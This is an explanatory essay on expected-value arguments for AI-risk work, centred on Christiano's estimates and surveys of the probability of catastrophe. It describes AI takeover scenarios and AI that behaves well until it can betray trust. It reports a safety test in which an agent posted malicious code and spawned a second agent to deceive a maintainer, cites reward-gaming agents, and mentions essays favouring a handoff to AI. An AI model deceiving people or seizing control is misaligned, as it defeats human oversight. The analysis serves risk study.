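# Is reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe worth significant effort? The expected-value reasoning

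## The question and a first estimate

The expected-value case for work on AI risk is an argument that people should put serious effort into preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Supporters multiply three quantities: the share of humanity's future that AI puts at risk, the fraction of that risk that more work would remove, and the value of the future. They use the argument to choose careers and direct donations. Critics dispute all three quantities, and some also object to multiplying them.

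In August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run prospects of AI, interviewed Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI. It asked him whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on reducing the risk from advanced AI. In the transcript, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated in a few sentences that one additional person might save about one part in 20,000 of the value of the whole future. He called this "a good deal".

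### Expected value and permanent loss

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $100. In principle, the same calculation applies to the future of humanity. If there is a 10% chance of losing everything, the future's expected value is 10% lower than it would be without that risk. A 20% chance of losing half of everything also lowers it by 10%. This fraction is the expected loss, L. It equals the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the share of the future's value that the catastrophe would remove.

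Christiano said he was reasoning as a longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who could ever live have not yet been born. His interviewers agreed to take this view for granted, so the interview contains no defence of it.

For a longtermist, the losses that matter most are permanent. Suppose the future lasts a million years and every year is worth the same. A disaster that halved the value of each year for a century, followed by a full recovery, would destroy 50 years' worth of value. A change that permanently lowered value by only 10% would destroy 100,000 years' worth. That is 2,000 times as much, although people living through the first century would find the recoverable disaster far worse.

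An existential catastrophe, the extreme case, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the concept. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, illustrates its importance with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all the history that civilisation could have.

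The boundary of "drastic" is blurry, but the calculation doesn't need a sharp one. Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that he draws no bright line between drastic and moderate losses. He considers the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, which is L. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value.

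Christiano uses "alignment" to mean making AI systems try to do what the people who build and use them intend. An aligned system can still make mistakes. A single misaligned system, which works towards some other goal, might be no worse than a bad employee. But Christiano told Filan that he worries about a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking, with perhaps ten billion humans and a hundred billion AI systems of human ability. If those systems pursued the wrong goals, people would have no comparably efficient workforce to replace them with. The systems could also resist replacement, since by default they would be running most of the militaries that mattered. He therefore thinks humanity might never be able to reverse a failure of alignment.

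### Christiano's estimate

The estimate has four steps:

1. Failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. L is therefore 0.10.
2. Good preparation could cut this to 5%. By preparation Christiano meant a sound theoretical picture, better information about whether the problem is real, and a body of people who understand it.
3. Few people work on the problem, so one more person could "easily" contribute a thousandth of that five-point change.
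4. A thousandth of 0.05 is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

In the second step, the risk falls by five percentage points, which is half its original level. The fourth step uses the five-point figure because the answer is a share of the future's whole value, not of the risk.

Christiano did not say in that passage how long the extra person would work, but later in the interview he spoke of a thousand full-time people halving the risk over 20 years. If both remarks describe the same scenario, the 1 in 20,000 figure is for 20 years of one person's work, which would be 1 in 400,000 per year.

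Even so, this is a large claim. In the million-year future imagined above, the recoverable disaster, which halves the world's value for a century, would destroy exactly 1/20,000 of the future's value. By this estimate, one person's work would do as much expected good as preventing that disaster. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to look closely at the inputs.

Christiano reached the 10% figure by judgement. He started from a presumption that any given problem is unlikely to reduce the future's value by that much, because the future could not survive many problems of that size. If a hundred separate problems each removed 10% of the remaining value, about one part in 38,000 would be left. He also expected developers to want AI that does what they ask. He weighed these points against two arguments for pessimism. Developers may be unable to distinguish a well-intentioned system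 from one that behaves well only until it can safely stop, and they may have no reliable test of good behaviour to use when selecting systems. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at roughly two to one.

He then listed the ways things could still turn out well, which he called "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. Ordinary trial and error might be enough. Researchers might solve the problem on paper in advance, which he gave at least a one-in-three chance. People might choose not to build systems they expect to destroy what they value. He pointed out that these chances are not independent, because a society too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordinating.

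The opening presumption drew objections when the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised the interview in a newsletter. One reader replied that it concerns where value comes from, not what is probable. The reader gave the example of a person falling from a 90-storey building: most of the expected utility is in the cases where a net happens to be waiting, but the person will still almost certainly die. Another commenter answered that effort should go to the worlds where it can make a difference, and that those are the worlds with few other threats.

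Both seem right, and together they clarify that L measures a share of expected value, so it gives most weight to the futures that would otherwise go well. Someone who thought humanity was probably doomed for many unrelated reasons could accept a 10% figure for L and still put the plain probability of an AI catastrophe much higher. The presumption therefore doesn't show that the plain probability is low.

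Christiano himself warned that he had made up the 10% and that it was "kind of a random number". He called all his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again. He would commit only to the figure being less than 50%, and more than 10% if advanced AI arrived soon.

He also stressed that the 10% covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that is not even trying to. It leaves out most of what people normally worry about with AI, such as a dictator using obedient AI systems to hold power forever, or a war fought with such systems. The expected loss from all AI risks must therefore be higher than the loss from misalignment alone, whichever estimates are used.

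The 2019 figures are now best read as a worked example. Christiano has since become far more pessimistic. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he told an audience in Toronto that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as rapidly as possible. (An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.) The field has also changed, and the third step relied on it being small. That step also divides a thousand people's achievement by a thousand, which gives their average effect, and this may differ a good deal from what the next person would add.

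### The general formula

Before he gave any numbers, Christiano stated the calculation in words. He asked what fraction of the expected future humanity loses by failing at alignment, and multiplied it by the elasticity of that loss to effort, divided by the amount of effort. Elasticity is a term from economics. The elasticity of risk to effort is the percentage fall in risk that a 1% rise in effort produces. With a symbol for the value of the future added, the formula is:

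**gain = V × L × elasticity × proportional rise in effort**

- V is the value the future would have if this particular risk did not exist.
- L is the fraction of V that the risk removes in expectation.
- The proportional rise in effort is the added work divided by the work already under way.

Suppose L is 10%, 200 people already work on the problem, and the elasticity is 0.1. One more person raises effort by 0.5%, which lowers the risk by 0.05% of its current level, from 10% to 9.995%. The gain is 0.005% of V, or 1 part in 20,000. Christiano supplied neither the 200 nor the 0.1, and other pairs of numbers would also give his answer. With 2,000 people and the same elasticity, the gain shrinks to 1 part in 200,000. The formula is reliable only for small additions, because the elasticity may change as a field grows. A single elasticity may not describe a change as large as halving the risk.

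The same structure applies to any problem. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk on how to find the best opportunities to do good, split the value of a little extra work into three factors:

- scale, the value of solving an extra 1% of the problem;
- tractability, the proportion of a solution that a given proportional increase in work brings;
- uncrowdedness, which is one divided by the total work going on.

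For AI risk, scale is V × L and tractability is the elasticity. Uncrowdedness is why a newcomer can do more in a field of 200 people than in one of 2,000. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the framework to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 on choosing causes for charitable funding, and the mathematical version to Cotton-Barratt in late 2014.

Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any of them ruins the case. Cotton-Barratt's example is the perpetual motion machine. Building one would be extremely valuable and almost nobody is trying, but the tractability is zero. A critic who thinks that present-day research has no bearing on future AI systems is making the same objection to alignment work, and no value of L, however large, answers it.

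Cotton-Barratt also distinguished two questions that "priority" can refer to. One is how much the world should spend on a problem in total. The other is how much good a little more spending would do, given what others already spend. AI Impacts' question about "significant effort" could mean either. Christiano answered for a marginal person, and the formula also estimates the value of marginal work. It can show that one more researcher is well worth the cost, but not whether the field should have a thousand people or a hundred thousand.

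V is the hardest quantity to estimate, but some decisions don't require an estimate of it. Suppose a donor is choosing between an alignment project that would save 1 in 20,000 of the future's value and a pandemic project that would save 1 in 100,000. The alignment project is five times as good whether the future holds ten billion lives or ten quadrillion, because V appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. This holds only if both projects protect the same future. If surviving a pandemic typically led to a shorter or poorer future than surviving the arrival of advanced AI, the donor would need a separate value of V for each project.

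V does not cancel when the alternative is saving lives now. A person could save 1,000 lives over a career by funding health programmes in poor countries. On Christiano's figure, alignment work does more good if V/20,000 is greater than 1,000 lives, which means the future must be worth more than 20 million lives. That is well below the number of people now alive. But if the estimate is a thousand times too optimistic, the threshold rises to 20 billion lives, more than twice the present world population, and the case for alignment work then depends on people who do not yet exist.

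In a table in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours equates a 1% reduction in extinction risk with saving a billion years of healthy life each year. If the 1% reduction is worth one year of that saving, the entire future is worth 100 billion healthy years, or about twelve for each person alive today. Christiano's 1 in 20,000 would then be worth five million healthy years. A longtermist would consider that valuation of the future absurdly low. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between the table's columns "extremely uncertain" and says that its choice of yardsticks no longer fully reflects its latest thinking.

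### The origin of the argument in Bostrom

The idea that the size of the future should dominate such comparisons comes mostly from two papers by Bostrom. The earlier one, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), points out that an advanced civilisation could spread through the local supercluster of galaxies and support a vast population there. Every second of delay wastes energy that could have sustained such lives, and on Bostrom's most conservative assumptions, this means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would therefore seem obliged to speed up technological progress.

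Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point loses the same amount in expectation. With several billion years available, a one-point reduction in risk is worth an even longer delay, which is how Bostrom arrived at "over 10 million years". For this kind of utilitarian, he wrote, maximising expected utility reduces to minimising existential risk.

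The title has caused some confusion. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many later writers use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes.

Bostrom's 2013 paper turned the argument into a general case for working on existential risk. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He also estimated V, and his lowest estimate, which does not assume any settlement of space, was 10^16 human lives. The reasoning assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists. A reader can reject these premises, and Bostrom said that they could be relaxed. He presented maxipok as an aid to setting priorities,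 not as an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends.

Bostrom's calculations give the value of a given reduction in risk, such as one percentage point or a millionth of one, but they do not show that anyone can achieve it. Christiano estimates the expected loss from one risk and also guesses how much one person can reduce that risk. His guess of 1 in 20,000 is large by the standards of this literature, so a reader who distrusts arguments built on a billionth of a percentage point can still take it seriously.

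Each factor in the formula needs its own evidence. L has two components, the probability of an AI catastrophe and the share of the future's value that one would remove, and the next two sections cover them in that order. V depends on how long the future lasts if humanity avoids this catastrophe. The elasticity and the rise in effort are covered together, in a discussion of how much additional work lowers the risk. The section after that repeats the calculation with a much smaller V that counts only people alive today. The remaining sections address objections to relying on the product: that the chance of making a difference is too small to act on, that the evidence is too weak or the work might do harm, and that the same effort would be better spent improving the futures in which humanity survives.

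## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to more than 50%. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use one term, usually p(doom), for several different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

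Christiano's 2023 estimates vary widely depending on the event. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. He gave a 20% chance that most people die, from any cause, within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. A journalist could fairly report any of the four as his p(doom), but none of them is L, which also depends on how much of the future's value the event would destroy.

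### Surveys and forecasting panels

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10, and the chance from all causes, including AI, at about 1 in 6. Both figures include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 88 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 specialists in AI. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction, and the median specialist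 gave 3%. Individual forecasts varied widely. Across both groups, excluding seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Someone who thinks the superforecasters and the specialists are equally likely to be right should use the average of their answers, about 1.7%, in an expected-value calculation. That is more than four times the lower figure, because high estimates move an average much more than low ones do.

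In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that the cause would be a human inability to control AI. The second outcome is a narrower version of the first and so cannot be more likely, which probably means that many respondents had no settled number in mind. Another question covered the long-run effect of human-level AI, with options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In Manifold's play-money prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders put a 69% chance on the median for the worst option rising above 5% in the next edition of the survey.

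The most detailed figures from 2026 come from a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe. The panel's ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The 2022 tournament had a question about the same event, so the median answers can stand side by side:

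| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's estimates for 2100 are close to the superforecasters' if progress is slow and close to the specialists' if it is rapid. That fits the idea that the two groups in 2022 disagreed partly about how fast AI would advance, although the panel was made up of different people. The panellists' written explanations also support this idea. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the median expert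 gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

Extinction is less likely than a catastrophe on this scale. The 2022 specialists thought it was a quarter as likely, and applying that ratio to the panel's 10% would give a 2.5% chance of extinction. But an AI takeover could happen without killing large numbers of people, so forecasts based on death tolls may leave out much of what worries Ord and Christiano.

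The probabilities rise steeply when the threshold is lower. The same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in a study by two MIT groups judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. Their definition of catastrophe included any loss above $100 billion. A disaster of that size would be terrible, but the world would recover, and the disaster would have almost no bearing on L.

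People who work on the problem give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Some said they would not count disempowerment as a catastrophe if human values survived it. People choose this work partly because they already think the risk is high, so their median is a poor guide to what experts in general believe. It may still be the better estimate of the risk if those who have studied the question longest understand it best.

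In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That is over three times the chance the tournament's specialists gave for the whole period to 2100. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures are not based on data. This objection applies to every number in this debate, and a later section discusses it.

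Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone could hold that view with a p(doom) of 2% or of 50%.

### One forecaster from 2019 to 2026

Surveys of different people at different times cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind, but Christiano has answered versions of the question for seven years. In 2021, two years after his 10% estimate, he told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and confirmed that this included the chance that alignment succeeds. His 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover is consistent with that range, although it sounds higher. If a takeover destroys somewhere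 between half and nine-tenths of the future's value, 22% corresponds to an L of 11% to 20%.

He also assumed realistic efforts at prevention when he gave the 22% estimate. He said he might give 50% if there were no policy effort to avoid a takeover.

In autumn 2026 his public warnings became much more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series organised by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He put the probability at the "coin flip" that Wells recorded. A few days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described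 the danger of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In the same interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave roughly a one in three chance that superintelligence, by which he meant AI far better than humans at almost everything, will exist within a year unless development slows.

These figures measure something different from the 10% of 2019, so they do not show a fivefold rise in one quantity. The early figures are shares of expected value with no deadline, while the recent ones are chances of takeover within a short period, and the highest of them assumes that nobody slows down. The coin-flip estimate is close to the 50% that he gave in 2023 for a world without policy efforts, though the two conditions are not identical.

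His view of the timing has changed far more. In 2021 he gave only a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most human work much faster. He now thinks something more powerful than that could plausibly arrive within one year. That leaves much less time for the preventive efforts that accounted for the difference between his 50% and 22% estimates, and this alone would justify a higher overall estimate.

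He also pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In Toronto he described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to convince the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

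Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that deceptive behaviour by AI systems would change his estimate. He had in mind a system that behaves well to earn trust and later betrays it. An agent that lies to finish an assigned task is less alarming, though it is clearly a step in that direction.

### How many things can cost a tenth of the future?

Christiano starts from the presumption that few problems can each reduce the future's value by 10%. If humanity can expect to keep at least half of the value its future could have, then at most six independent problems can be that large, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. In a list of a hundred independent problems, at least 94 must therefore be smaller.

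The inference depends on the future already having a high expected value, and Christiano did not argue for that. Rohin Shah later added a link in his newsletter summary to a comment that tries to make that argument. The commenter distinguishes fragile worlds, which face a hundred such problems, from robust worlds, which face none.

Suppose robust and fragile worlds are equally likely, and each of the hundred problems in a fragile world carries a 10% chance of total loss. Fragile worlds then keep 0.9^100, or about 1/38,000, of their value on average, so nearly all the expected value is in the robust ones. For any one of the hundred problems, the plain probability that it exists and would destroy everything if nothing else did so first is 5%. Yet eliminating it would raise the future's expected value by only about three parts in a million (L is 0.0003%), because in a fragile world the other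 99 problems would remain.

One reader suggested that summaries of Christiano's interviews should call his figures "value-conditioned probabilities", and another objected to calling them probabilities at all. The second reader has the stronger case. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether their children will survive AI, while the three in a million is more useful for deciding which problem to work on.

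According to a further comment, the robust worlds should not settle the decision either. If those worlds turn out well whatever people do, effort in them achieves nothing. The worlds that ought to guide action may instead contain one very dangerous problem, where civilisation loses 10% of the future's value if it takes the problem seriously and 90% if it does not. Taking the problem seriously in such a world saves 80% of the future's value.

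The presumption is a reasonable starting point for a problem about which nothing else is known, but it weakens quickly once there is specific information. AI could take over most of the world's decisions, so if the list has six places, AI is an obvious candidate for one of them. The arithmetic also allows for a single problem that reduces humanity's potential by 90%. In 2021 Christiano used the same reasoning to emphasise how bad the AI problem is. Ten successive reductions of 20% would leave 11% of humanity's potential, so a problem that causes a 20% reduction must be among the worst.

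### Saving throws

The other reason for Christiano's relatively low figure was his list of saving throws, or ways a catastrophe might still be averted. A catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so several mediocre chances can combine into good odds of avoiding one. Three of the saving throws are trial and error, a solution on paper, and a refusal to build dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

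The weak point, as Christiano recognised, is the assumption that the throws are independent. Suppose society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each throw fails 20% of the time in a competent society and 80% of the time in an incompetent one. Each throw still has a 50% chance of failing overall. But the chance that all three fail is now the average of 0.2^3 and 0.8^3, or 26%, which is more than double the 12.5% for independent throws.

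Correlation also changes what people should learn from early failures. If the throws were independent, the third would still have a 50% chance of failing after two failures. In the correlated example, two failures are strong evidence that the society is the incompetent one, and the chance that the third throw fails rises to 76%. Someone who sees companies race ahead before researchers have solved the problem on paper should therefore become more pessimistic about coordination too, and by more than that single failure might suggest.

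Christiano mentioned an effect in the opposite direction, since partial successes can add up. A problem that proves somewhat easier than feared, a partial theoretical understanding and a little restraint might together be enough to avoid a catastrophe, even if none would suffice alone. Multiplying the chances of outright failure ignores partial successes and so overstates the risk. He did not say which effect is larger.

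### Doubts about power-seeking AI

Shah's newsletter also covered three other researchers who were more optimistic than most of the field in 2019. Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by longtermists. He expected problems to show up early and AI researchers to fix them, because nobody wants to build a misaligned system. But he put the chance of doom at 70% if capabilities jumped suddenly instead of growing gradually.

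The economist Robin Hanson expected incremental progress and thought human-level AI was probably centuries away. He thought it was useful to have perhaps a hundred people watching the problem, but argued that effort would be far more productive once there were concrete designs to study. His forecast now looks much less plausible, and his argument about timing now supports doing more, because researchers have powerful systems to study.

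The philosopher David Thorstad goes after the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power in the first place. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes as his target a six-step argument by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who in 2021 was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can plan and act towards goals (65%).
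2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows into the complete disempowerment of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

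Steps 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals can all be expected to want power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that agents don't always pursue what is useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument also requires that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would want some power.

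Supporters point to systems that have learned the wrong goal. One agent, trained to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that errors like these will continue, but he thinks they are weak evidence about more capable systems. In a well-known hypothetical, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it rejected the idea on moral grounds. He infers that a system with a broad grasp of human morality is unlikely to pursue a badly worded goal by such harmful means.

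In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with nine places where it might stay. If these ten outcomes have different rewards, assigned at random, the highest reward will be in the room nine times out of ten. A patient agent heads for the highest reward, so nine in ten such agents will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result, showing that for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

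Thorstad has several objections to drawing a prediction from this:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, and the theorem covers only the former.
- The result depends on how one counts outcomes. Replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and the same reasoning implies that most agents will go and count sheep.
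- Agents do not get their goals from a random shuffle. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her did not arrive at that preference by luck, and lengthening the list of possible crimes does not make the person likelier to commit one. Training also selects goals, if imperfectly.

The last objection is the most damaging, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals without asking how training chooses among them.

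Defenders of the power-seeking argument can answer some of this. GPT-4o's reply is evidence of what a model writes when asked a moral question, but a model that gives the right answer may not act on it. The UK test is evidence of what an agent did when people stood in the way of its task. Still, by Thorstad's standards, the incident is closer to a bank robbery than to world domination.

Christiano's account of how humanity might lose control also depends less on AI systems seeking to dominate. In the default scenario he described to Filan, the world drifts out of human control. People become like a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions, sees nothing happen, and can't find out who is responsible. This requires AI systems that do most of the work and have the wrong goals, but none of them has to set out to conquer anyone. Thorstad could fairly ask why so many systems trained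 to follow instructions would end up with goals that bad, and nobody has a conclusive answer.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which is weaker than showing that the danger is small. A reader he persuades might cut Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 10%, which would lower the product from 5% to 0.8%. Cutting the third step to 10% as well would lower it to 0.2%, about half the superforecasters' figure for extinction. At 0.2%, if a catastrophe removes all of the future's value and the rest of Christiano's 2019 estimate is unchanged, one more person working to reduce the risk would save about one part in a million of that value, instead of one part in 20,000.

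## How much of the future's value a catastrophe would remove

The probability of an AI catastrophe equals L only if the catastrophe would leave nothing of value behind. After an AI takeover, the machines might build a civilisation worth having, or humans might live on without power. When several outcomes are possible, L is the sum of their separate contributions:

**L = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + …**

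Each p is the probability of one outcome, and each s is the share of V that this outcome would remove. An outcome that keeps 30% of V has an s of 0.7.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose the total chance of catastrophe is 20%, close to the 22% that Christiano gave for a takeover in 2023, and that it divides like this:

- **Extinction with nothing afterwards (4%).** An AI might help someone release a pathogen that kills everyone, or it might destroy humanity and then break down because it could not maintain its own hardware. This removes all of V.
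- **Takeover by an AI whose future has some value (10%).** Humans die out and the AI builds a civilisation of its own. The share removed depends on what that civilisation is worth.
- **Takeover in which humans survive with little power (6%).** Suppose for now that this removes 90% of V.

The first outcome adds 4 percentage points to L and the last adds 5.4. The middle one adds anything from 2 to 10 points across the cases below:

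| Share of V that the AI's future keeps | Points added by the middle outcome | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 19.4% |
| 30% | 7 | 16.4% |
| 80% | 2 | 11.4% |

L is about two-fifths lower in the bottom row than in the top row. This difference is small compared with the disagreement over probabilities, where estimates vary by a factor of more than a hundred.

The 90% figure for the last outcome is doubtful, though. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. This is one reason he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25%, but he still expects about half of the people then alive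 to die. Even an AI that used a billionth of its resources on humans would use the rest for its own purposes, and nearly all the value of the future depends on those purposes.

If so, the last two outcomes keep about the same share of V, and L no longer depends on how the 16% chance of takeover is divided between them. L is 20% if both outcomes keep 0% of V and 7.2% if both keep 80%. Greenblatt reaches a similar view through different reasoning. He thinks that someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover rose from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't act very differently.

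The survivors might live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that farmed animals suffer because people extract something useful from them, whereas a very advanced AI would have no use for humans and could support them using few of its resources. Even so, *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares such a future to the way people have conserved giant pandas, and counts it as an existential catastrophe if its total value is near zero.

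### What an unaligned AI's future might be worth

Christiano made some allowance for this in his 10% estimate in 2019. The last reason for optimism he gave AI Impacts was "Even if you have unaligned AI, it's probably not that bad," though he added that this reason "doesn't do much of the work".

He had given his reasons in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Forced to guess, he estimated that an unaligned AI pursuing its own ends would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it, but he said more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%. If an unaligned AI's future keeps a quarter of V, a 10% expected loss corresponds to about a 13% chance of such a future.

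Much of Christiano's essay distinguishes whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so deserves moral concern, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A conscious AI might want a universe with nothing worthwhile in it. Over the long run, what the AI wants matters more than whether it is conscious, because its wants determine what it does with the stars. Christiano thought that people who are happy to let AI inherit the universe tend to picture the AI as a child. He found it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads from galaxy to galaxy, maximising some strange analogue of profit.

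His hopeful argument compares AIs to aliens. Many people would think it wrong for humans to ruin an alien civilisation for their own benefit, and an AI that arose from a process much like human evolution might deserve similar consideration. He imagined a deliberately implausible plan in which researchers simulate evolution until a civilisation appears, test whether its members would treat others decently, and hand the real world over to them if they pass. He reasoned that if one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor, many kinds probably would be.

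Christiano would consider an AI a good successor only if he preferred giving it control to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's, so one worth 30% would fail. He still strongly preferred aligned AI to a successor that met this standard, because people who still control their future can keep thinking about what they want from it.

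Others are more optimistic about futures controlled by AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes the belief that futures controlled by unaligned AIs would be worthless partly to the stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that future AI systems will, in expectation, live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be wiser than they are and less prone to terrible moral mistakes.

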